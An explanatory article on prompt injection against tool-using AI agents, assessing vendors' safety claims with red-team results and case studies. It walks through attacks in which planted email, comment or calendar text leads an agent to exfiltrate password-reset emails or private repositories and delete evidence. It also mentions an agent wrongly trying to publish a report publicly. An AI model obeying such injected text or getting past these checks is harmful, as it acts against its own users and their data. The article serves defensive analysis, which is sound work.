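# Prompt injection in AI agents with tool access, and how to judge vendors' claims that it is not an issue

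## How text that an agent reads can become an action it takes

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker places an instruction inside text the model is given, such as a web page to summarise or a CV to score, and the model follows the instruction instead of treating it as part of the material. In early chatbots, the usual result was a silly or embarrassing answer. The attack can now do more harm because companies sell language models as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out its commands, which can include sending mail, deleting files, running code and paying for things.

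People disagree about how much of the problem remains. Some say current safeguards have largely dealt with it, some say it comes from how customers set up their agents and isn't a flaw in the product, and others say nobody can remove it from the model at all. Which view is right depends on how a language model receives its input.

### One sequence for everything

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The software around it builds every answer by repeatedly adding a likely token to the end and running the model again on the longer sequence.

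Anyone who builds a product on a model must therefore put everything the model needs into that sequence, including commands, which have no separate input. The operator, the company or developer that runs the product, supplies standing instructions, called the system prompt, about what the assistant is for and how it should behave. The user's request follows, and the text of any web pages, documents or messages the software has fetched goes in as well. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) adds the earlier conversation and the model's own written reasoning to the list, and describes the whole as "a single continuous stream of tokens".

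Developers use special tokens called role markers to label each stretch of text as coming from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. The labels also rank the text by authority. According to Ye and colleagues, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should use text under the tool label as information, never as instructions. An email that an assistant fetches arrives under the tool label, so in principle an instruction inside it has no authority.

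In practice, the ranking is a habit the model learned in training. A role marker is a token that, like any other text, shifts the probabilities of the tokens after it. After good training, it usually shifts them the right way. In a file system, code checks the user's rights and refuses to open the file if they are missing. No such check stands between the tool label and the model's next output. A technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, named only as David C, made the same point in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, writing that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'".

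The effect can occur without an attacker. In *Prompt injection*, a series of blog posts, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes an accident from June 2024. Someone had built a demonstration that answered questions about one of Willison's programs by searching its documentation for relevant passages and combining them with the user's question in a single prompt. When a user asked about the meaning of life, the demonstration answered in the character of a witty gerbil. The search had retrieved a passage from the program's release notes containing an example prompt that requested a gerbil, and the model acted on it.

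### The agent loop

A model on its own produces only text. To let it act, developers describe a set of tools in the prompt and specify a format for requesting them. Such a request, known as a tool call, names the tool and gives details such as a search term, or the recipient and body of a message. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) cites as background two early research systems that showed how this could work. Toolformer trained a model to write calls to other programs and to select the program, timing and arguments. ReAct alternated written reasoning with actions and observations of their results.

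A model that makes such calls in a loop to achieve a goal is an agent. Willison (2025) uses the short definition "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Suppose a user has connected a mail account to an assistant that can search, read, send and delete messages, and asks it to summarise the morning's inbox. Seven of the eight messages waiting are ordinary. The eighth, from a stranger, contains instructions addressed to the assistant. The loop then runs as follows.

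1. The software assembles the sequence from the operator's instructions, the descriptions of the tools and the user's request, and passes it to the model.
2. The model outputs a tool call that asks for the unread messages.
3. The software contacts the mail server with the user's login, receives the eight messages and adds their text to the sequence under the tool label.
4. The model runs again on the whole sequence, which now includes the stranger's instructions. It outputs either a finished summary, which ends the loop, or another tool call.
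5. The software carries out any further call, adds the result to the sequence and returns to step 4.

The attack takes effect at step 4. If the model treats the eighth message only as material to summarize, the summary mentions a stranger who sent odd instructions, and nothing else happens. If the model follows the message, it uses its next tool call to act on the stranger's instructions. The software in step 5 receives a correctly formed request, just like one based on the user's own wishes. In a simple loop like this, the call doesn't record which part of the sequence led to it.

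Because each result feeds into the next call, one message can also set off a series of actions. Greshake and colleagues reported in 2023 that models might carry out an attacker's goal from a high-level description, without step-by-step instructions.

Loops like this are easy to write. Willison, agreeing with the developer Thomas Ptacek, calls a simple one the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the first exercise in most programming courses. To know where it is exposed, an organisation therefore has to count the agents its staff have built as well as those it bought.

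### Where the name comes from

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments in which he asked GPT-3, then a current OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to output something else, and GPT-3 followed that instruction instead of translating. It did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022) gave the attack its name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) claimed credit for naming the attack but not for discovering it.

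Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack on websites. When a careless site pastes a visitor's input into a database command, the database can run part of the input as code. Programmers reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as part of the command. In 2022 Willison hoped somebody would build the same separation into language models. By April 2023 a note on the post called this extremely difficult, "if not impossible", with the designs then in use.

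The first attack on a product came within days. A recruitment startup's Twitter bot used GPT-3 to reply to any post mentioning remote work, and strangers got it to post nonsense and reveal its instructions.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In those first cases the attacker typed the hostile text straight into the system, which makes them direct prompt injections. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places the text in content that the system will later fetch or receive, and needs no access to the system itself. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's chatbot, code-completion tools and test applications they had built on GPT-4. The possible carriers they list include public web pages, social media posts, imported code, stored documents and incoming email. All of these are untrusted content, meaning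 text or images that someone other than the user or the operator could have created.

David C gives an example from recruitment. A firm uses a model to score CVs against its requirements, and one candidate hides an instruction in their CV. The model follows it and recommends the candidate for interview, even though the recruiter typed nothing unusual and the candidate never used the firm's system directly. For an organisation, this is the more serious form of prompt injection because it harms an employee or customer who is using the product as intended.

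Some attacks are hard to sort by the channel they arrive through. Greshake and colleagues include one in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The hostile text then arrives as the user's own input, although the user did not write it.

Jailbreaking, which is distinct from prompt injection, is a user's attempt to get a model to break its own rules, for instance by giving instructions for making a weapon. In a March 2024 post, Willison distinguishes the two by whether trusted and untrusted text have been combined. If they haven't, there is no prompt injection, only a user working against the model's safety training. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor or, at worst, helps a user who already meant harm, whereas a prompt injection makes an application act against the person using it.

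The difference matters to buyers because, as Willison warns, a filter trained on jailbreaks may block a request for a napalm recipe but let through an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures. Forwarding sales figures is an ordinary office task, and it becomes an attack only because of who is asking and where the figures go.

However, the term is not used consistently. Greshake and colleagues apply "prompt injection" to users who get around a chatbot's content restrictions, which Willison would call jailbreaking. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text imitates a more privileged role. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* describes an argument on X in which specialists could not agree whether one of Goodside's later attacks qualified. A vendor's figure for "prompt injection" may therefore cover a mix of attacks, and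 readers can tell which ones only from the description of the test.

### An older problem: the confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem, the "confused deputy", long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what it calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage in a system billing file, which customers had no right to change. In the version in UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a customer names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system checks that the compiler may write to that file and allows it, so the debugging output overwrites the billing data.

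The compiler is the deputy. It acted for a customer while holding authority that the customer lacked, and the operating system checked the compiler's rights but not who had made the request. An agent with access to a mailbox is in the same position. The user has given it permission to read and send mail. The stranger who wrote the eighth message has no rights in that mailbox, but the mail server checks only the user's login.

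David C prefers this comparison to the one with SQL injection, which suggests that a complete technical fix must exist. Programmers can repair a compiler like Hardy's so that it uses the right authority for each file, but the article argues that language models are "inherently confusable", which others dispute. The comparison also gives a simple way to estimate the possible damage. If a model's output can trigger a tool call, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

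### The same message with different permissions

That estimate depends on what the agent can do. The mail assistant shows this, because the hostile message stays the same while the tools change. The message does not work every time, because models do not give the same output on every run (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*), so an instruction that fails once may succeed on a later attempt.

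Suppose the user copies the eight messages into a chat window and asks for a summary from a model that has no tools. The model can only put text on the screen. A successful injection can make the summary omit a payment reminder, or present a fraudulent link as something the user needs to open. Greshake and colleagues list wrong summaries of emails and recommendations of scam websites among the likely results, and they worry that readers will trust a model's confident tone. Willison considers the risk limited when an application has no private data or tools, and gives the example of a translation program that starts talking like a pirate. These judgements are compatible, because some harm is possible but only if the user acts on the false summary.

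With **read access only**, the assistant fetches the mail itself, so the user may never see the eighth message. The model can also search the rest of the mailbox, so contracts, medical letters and login codes can enter the same sequence as the stranger's instructions. If the assistant's output goes only to the user's screen, the private material stays with the user, and the harm is again a bad summary.

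That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because any request a program makes to an outside web address can carry data. Willison notes that this includes loading an image or offering a link for the user to click. A chat window that displays images from arbitrary addresses can therefore send data out, even if no one listed that as a permission. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. Willison lists fourteen reports, from April 2023 to February 2025, of injections that could exfiltrate data from commercial products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. This kind of fix prevents the theft but makes the model no less likely to follow injected instructions.

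**Permissions to send and delete** are write permissions, which let an agent change things outside the conversation. In an example from Willison's talk, an incoming message leads an imaginary mail assistant called Marvin to find the user's password-reset emails, forward them to the attacker, and then delete both the forwarded copies and the incoming message. Someone with a valid reset email can often take over the account it belongs to, so the damage can extend beyond the mailbox. Meanwhile, the user may receive a good summary of the seven ordinary messages.

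Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), guidance for developers, describes an almost identical case with an assistant called Email-Bot. A spam message containing an injection makes the bot read the user's private inbox and send its contents to the attacker. Meta adds that the hijacked bot could also send fraudulent messages to the user's friends, who would see a familiar name as the sender. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues had already described how an assistant that both reads and sends mail could pass the hostile text on to other people's assistants, so that the injection would spread like a computer worm.

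### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

In June 2025 Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination that makes the theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. An agent with all three can pass its user's data to an attacker. Removing any one prevents that particular theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, reads no hostile text, or cannot send the data out. The mail assistant with permission to send has all three through a single connected account, since the inbox holds both private letters and strangers' messages, and the assistant can email their contents to an attacker.

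People can assemble the trifecta without noticing. Willison is especially critical of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. One may read private files and another fetch web pages, and each seems reasonable alone. A single connector can also be enough. The one offered by GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can read public comments, open a user's private projects and publish proposed changes. Researchers at Invariant Labs posted a public comment containing instructions, and an agent using the connector read it, looked into the user's private projects and published descriptions of them.

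The trifecta describes only data theft. An attacker who wants to destroy something or spend someone else's money doesn't need to get data out, and often doesn't need the agent to read anything private. Untrusted content and a write permission are enough. If the mail assistant could delete mail but not send it, the eighth message could still lead it to empty the inbox. A shopping agent with a stored payment card could order the wrong goods from the wrong seller after reading a single product page. Neither attack leaks a secret, so a security review that looked only for leaks would pass both agents.

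Willison raised this point in November 2025 against Meta's guidance that an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties. The first two, processing untrustworthy input and having access to sensitive systems or private data, roughly match their counterparts in the trifecta. Meta widened the third from communicating externally to "change state or communicate externally", and Willison welcomed the change because it covered destructive actions. But Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", including untrustworthy input with the ability to change things. Willison objected that an agent with this pair can do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that "sensitive systems" covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without that property could write only to places of no consequence,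 such as an isolated test environment. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

The two positions are close on Ayzenberg's reading, since an inbox that an agent can empty is itself a sensitive system. But that reading is easy to miss, and a manager who takes "sensitive" to mean "confidential" will approve an agent that can delete public web pages or place orders. It is safer to ask separately what an agent that handles untrusted content could send out and what it could change.

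### What current agents can do

Both questions apply to products that consumers can buy. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, where previously they had required a $100 plan. The same announcement extended Dots to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Meta's Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct compete with Dots.

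A user who connects a mail account and a payment method gives such an agent the whole trifecta and the power to spend money. These agents can also receive messages through a growing number of channels. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Dots work with the workplace chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, and that OpenAI plans to make them available by text message. A message from a colleague's compromised account can then reach the agent as easily as spam does.

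According to Forlini, the everyday jobs that OpenAI uses to measure its agents include ordering groceries, booking classes and unsubscribing from email lists. To unsubscribe, an agent has to read mail from bulk senders, most of them strangers to the user, and then act on what it has read. This is the same situation as the mail assistant's, and it arises in ordinary use of the product.

Supervision has also loosened. In October 2025 Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, advised users of the company's Atlas browser to give its agent narrow tasks when it was logged in to their accounts. Willison quotes Stuckey as saying that adding ingredients to a shopping cart was generally safer than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". A year later Dent (2026), in *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents*, described Dots as proactive agents that can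 work without any supervision or assistance. Such an agent starts tasks that nobody has just asked for, so the user has fewer chances to notice one that came from someone else.

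## The case that current safeguards have largely dealt with the problem

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that an agent can run with little supervision and still be safer than one whose user approves every step. It made this case in August 2026, when it changed the default setting of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would run in "auto mode" from 14 August. In this mode, the software checks each action automatically and either allows or blocks it, instead of asking the user to approve it. On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week, extending it well beyond programmers.

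Anthropic's staff have made the claim more strongly. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) recalls interviewing Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic at a conference the month before. When he asked how the company runs Claude Code safely given the threat of prompt injection, they said that almost everyone at Anthropic uses auto mode, and Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". After the announcement, Shihipar wrote on Twitter that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta".

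Wu also made the narrower claim that auto mode carries much less risk of an injection or a data leak than a typical human reviewer does. An agent could easily do better than the average reviewer and still be vulnerable to many attacks, so the two claims need different evidence, and Anthropic has published some for each.

### A check on each side of the model

Auto mode adds two checks to the agent loop, one before the model acts on fetched text and another before the software carries out a tool call.

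The incoming check uses what Anthropic calls probes, which scan web pages, file contents and other tool results for attempts to take over the agent. When a probe flags something, the software adds a warning to the model's input. Anthropic doesn't mention removing the suspicious text, so this protection seems to depend partly on the model heeding the warning.

The outgoing check is a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each tool call. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive, aimed outside the user's own environment, or different from what the user asked for. After a block, Claude usually tries a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval each time.

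Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other decisions depend on context. Before approving a code upload, for example, the classifier checks whether the destination is the team's private store, where uploads are routine, or a public one, where the upload would be a leak. A user's own permission rules still apply, except for rules so broad that they would let almost any code run without the classifier checking it.

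The classifier partly addresses the confused deputy problem. It has no record of who prompted an action, but it can compare the action with the user's request and block it if the two match poorly.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 explains that the company uses both probes and a classifier because each examines something different, so an attacker who gets past the probes still has to get past the classifier. The hostile eighth message in the mail assistant's inbox would steal the password-reset emails only if the probes missed it or the model ignored their warning, the model then followed the instruction, and the classifier let the forwarded mail through. If each check missed one attack in ten (an invented figure) and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both.

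The multiplication is wrong if the same attacks tend to defeat both checks. A message that reads like ordinary office correspondence and makes a routine request, such as Willison's earlier example of an email asking an assistant to forward the sales figures, contains little that the probes would flag or the classifier would block. Testing is needed to show how often both checks fail together, but Anthropic's main test of the pair, on browser agents, reports only their combined effect.

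### Better than a person clicking "approve"

Anthropic starts its comparison with human reviewers from its own usage data, in which users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that this could mean most prompts are harmless, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions also start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt.

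To measure how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a study environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without actually running the command.

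Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People also refused less often as a session went on, from about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed level.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode had allowed. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through. Someone who saw only a few prompts a day might do better than these testers, but the figures give little support to the idea that routine approval is a useful second check.

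Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still let 11% of the commands through. Being safer than an inattentive human is a low bar. The testers also had no stake in the projects they were working on, and a developer guarding a company's live database might check more carefully. More importantly for prompt injection, the vendor supplied the dangerous command, rather than hostile text steering an agent towards it. The study is good evidence for Wu's comparison with reviewers, but it provides very little evidence about whether Anthropic has "mitigated every attack".

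Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. At the level of damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested.

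That difference is harder to interpret than the one in the study. Users chose their own mode rather than being assigned one at random, so those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or work. The measure also combines prompt injection with the agent's own mistakes, and the three internal incidents that Anthropic describes as auto mode's successes all involved the agent's mistakes. In one, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Willison treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate problems and worries more about injection.

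### What outside testers found

The most direct evidence on injection comes from Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned. It compared Claude Code with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. Codex's counterpart to auto mode is called Auto-review. The testers used 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per configuration. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action in real use, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for login details.

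| Model and setting | Attack success rate, per attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% for each |
| Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Full Access | 19.03% |

Auto mode had few attacks left to stop in this test, though the zeros are still impressive. If the 0.09% is an average over the same three models, it amounts to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack before either check was applied. Safeguards made a much larger difference in Codex, where turning on Auto-review cut successes from about 137 to 42.

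Anthropic itself states several limits of the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so that every tested model would face attacks it had not seen. This made the comparison fairer, but it also meant the attacks were not revised to get past auto mode. Both agents used the same browser connection, built by Trajectory Labs, and the test left out the protections in the two companies' own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model, not of every safeguard a customer might have.

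The comparison with OpenAI needs particular care. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort, "max", while the Claude models ran at "high". OpenAI had also released a newer Auto-review the week before Anthropic published, which Anthropic notes could change the results. The gap also varied by task, with the OpenAI models doing worse on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots.

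To address the same problem, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. Such training gives a model practice against a very large number of attacks, but nearly one attempt in five still succeeded in Codex with Full Access. Practice against one attacker evidently doesn't carry over completely to attacks from another.

Willison replied that he would love to believe the Trajectory Labs result but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a malicious software package comes with normal-looking setup instructions, the agent runs a program they recommend, and the program sends out whatever data it can reach. Running a package's setup program is an ordinary part of coding, so the harm comes from what the program does after the classifier has approved it. On 27 August, Willison reported in *Breaking Claude Code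 Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly. In a two-week pilot, it inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and looked for ones that auto mode would miss. The attacks covered data exfiltration, safety-related threats and a broader range of failures. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the classifier again on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

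On this held-out set, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on attacks Anthropic had not seen is good evidence that the company did more than patch the examples it received. But the 7% includes those examples, so it does not measure performance on unseen attacks alone.

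Anthropic fairly warns against taking 7% as the miss rate in real use, because Apollo built the attacks to find the classifier's weak points. But someone attacking a company's agent would also look for weak points, and in that case the 7% may be a better guide than the zero from Trajectory Labs. The 7% covers only the classifier, and a real injection would first have to get past the probes and the model.

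### The browser results

Anthropic's own browser test shows more clearly what the two checks contribute, because it includes models that are easy to attack. The system card for Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, describes 129 test environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. Anthropic kept these environments out of training and selected them so that the model always saw the attack. Each environment included a program that checked whether the attack had worked. The models ran in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that can use a browser, and the attacker had ten attempts at each scenario.

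The results below are for models that reason in writing before they act.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Scenarios with at least one success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
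| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 attracted the most attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested in a headline that the model may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but noted that the result of zero successful attacks holds only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was far more resistant than Opus 4.8, but attackers still succeeded at least once in 11 scenarios.

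The results for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 are stronger evidence for auto mode. Roughly 400 of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. Against Mythos 5, roughly 380 succeeded without safeguards and none with auto mode. Each model was the same in both conditions, so the improvement came from the added checks. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that the problem is largely under control, since it suggests that a company can protect even a vulnerable model by screening its inputs and outputs.

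A customer who switches on auto mode gains less than the table suggests. Anthropic says that Cowork always runs with probes, even outside auto mode, and that it turned them off to measure the model alone. The table has no column for probes without the classifier, so it doesn't show how much auto mode adds to the protection customers already have. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself, on its own product.

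Anthropic's other test results were less favourable. For coding, it used Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan that improves its attacks by repeated trial. Shade developed its attacks against earlier models in 40 scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against newer models. Without safeguards, it succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5, and at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With probes on, it succeeded in 0.18% of attempts, and at least once in four scenarios. The published coding results don't include the classifier, although Claude Code was the first product to make auto mode the default.

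In tests where the model operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 scenarios, with or without probes. The probes helped some models less than others. In the coding test, attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in eight scenarios without the probes and in eleven when Anthropic turned the probes on, although the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%.

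Anthropic says these conditions deliberately favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a reasonable argument for treating the scenario counts as pessimistic. The argument is weaker for widely used products, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on a private copy.

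### The trend, and a public challenge

Part of the optimism comes from how fast the figures have improved. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded in 8.0% of the attacks that Claude Opus 4.5 encountered without safeguards. The rate was 7.6% with Anthropic's older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic has since changed the test, so the 1.4% can't be compared directly with the later zeros, but the drop shows that better safeguards can make a large difference without any change to the model.

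Progress has been less steady when models control a whole screen. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, reported that attackers broke through in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards. Opus 4.8, a later model, still failed in 8 of 14 scenarios (also 57.1%) with probes on, while Opus 5 failed in one. If the tests are comparable, nearly all of the improvement came with Opus 5, and buyers can't assume that each new release will be more resistant than the last.

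In one open challenge, members of the public sent about 6,000 emails trying to extract a secret from an AI assistant, and none succeeded. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to read their mail, because strangers can email it. But the challenge tested only whether the assistant would leak a secret, not whether a message could get it to delete files or pay an invoice. Readers also can't tell from the number of emails how many came from skilled attackers.

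### Which model answers

Results for a later Claude model raise a practical difficulty with all these figures. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. They are the same model, but Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. These safeguards can pass requests that look risky to another model, often the older Opus 4.8. This mechanism is separate from auto mode and is meant to stop users from doing harm, not to protect them from injected text.

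Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 against attacks with these safeguards on, so that the results would reflect what customers get. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in one coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded among the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With a stronger attacker, other models answered 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through one of those models. None succeeded among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

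These results partly support the optimistic view, since the newest model in the test resisted every coding attack that reached it. But the customer was using a combination of models, and the weaker one received the riskiest-looking requests. paddo concludes that the safety mechanism itself is the weakest link in the combination. The coding tasks resembled cyberattacks, so heavy use of the substitute was to be expected, and it would presumably be rarer in office work. In the computer-use test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came through a substitute model, and the other eight did not.

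Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November. Fable and Mythos again share one underlying model, and Fable has the stronger misuse safeguards. A buyer who sees a low attack success rate therefore still needs to ask which model will answer when a safeguard is triggered, and whether the vendor tested that setup.

### Anthropic's own reservations

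Anthropic's written advice is more cautious than its staff's remarks. The company believes auto mode reduces risk for most users, but says the mode "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classification. In August it left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so their administrators could review the change, although it planned to make the mode their default too. It also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

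That last recommendation sends the most dangerous decisions back to human reviewers, who caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It can still make sense if people review a few important changes instead of constant prompts. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, so they seem to pay more attention when the decision is substantial.

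## The case that it is not a flaw in the product

In February 2026, Anthropic declined to fix a prompt injection problem in Claude Desktop Extensions, which are add-ons for its desktop app. LayerX, a browser security company, had found that a calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on a user's computer. The attack worked only if the user had connected a calendar, had an extension that could run code, and asked Claude to look at recent events and deal with them. LayerX gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic replied that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

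A threat model describes the attacks that a product's designers intend it to withstand. Anthropic argued to the press that the attack depended on what the user had installed and allowed, but didn't deny that it worked. Other vendors have closed reports of working attacks for different reasons. Together these reasons make up the view that prompt injection is real but isn't a flaw in the product.

### The security boundary

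Security teams usually call something a vulnerability when it lets a person do something the system's rules forbid, such as reading another customer's files. On this view, a report that someone talked a chatbot into odd behaviour in their own session does not describe a breach, because that person gained nothing that belonged to anyone else.

Microsoft took this position in early 2026, after the engineer John Russell published four issues in its Copilot assistant. They included making Copilot reveal its system prompt, bypassing a restriction on file types, and running commands inside Copilot's isolated Linux environment. According to a summary by the security company TecnetOne, Microsoft replied that the behaviour crossed no defined security boundary, affected only the user's own session and gave nobody unauthorised data or extra privileges. The blog HackingPassion quotes Microsoft as closing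 the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities".

The decision followed published criteria. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click or otherwise take part, the rating is Important. An attack that only influences the model's output is rated lower, and Microsoft doesn't count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, also says that revealing a system prompt isn't a vulnerability in itself, though it can become one if the prompt contains secrets or enforces security rules.

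These criteria are reasonable, and they don't dismiss prompt injection as a whole. For example, a stranger's message that stole password-reset emails would count as Critical. But the argument about a user's own session works only when the user typed the hostile text. In an indirect injection, the instructions come from someone else and run in the victim's session, so confining the attack to that session doesn't protect the victim. The criteria also cover data and privileges better than the accuracy of the reports an assistant writes, which can matter just as much to a company that relies on those reports.

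### Deceiving the user

Google gave a different reason in autumn 2025. Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, had shown that Google's assistant, Gemini, would read characters hidden from people in a calendar invitation. The event looked ordinary in the calendar, but Gemini gave a false organiser and meeting link. According to FireTail's account, relayed in BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability*, Google said the attack "can only result in social engineering" and that taking action "would not make our users less prone to such attacks".

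Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful. Google's argument has some force because a fraudster can send an ordinary invitation with a false name and a malicious link, and nobody expects a calendar program to detect every lie. Even if Google removed the invisible characters, visible lies would still get through. The harm happens only if the user believes the message and acts on it.

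However, a person can inspect an ordinary fraudulent invitation. In FireTail's test, the visible event gave no warning, and the false details came from an assistant that the user had reason to trust. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, vict0ni's page about the research, adds that the victim didn't have to accept the invitation before Gemini read it. The attacker had therefore manipulated the assistant before anyone could be careful.

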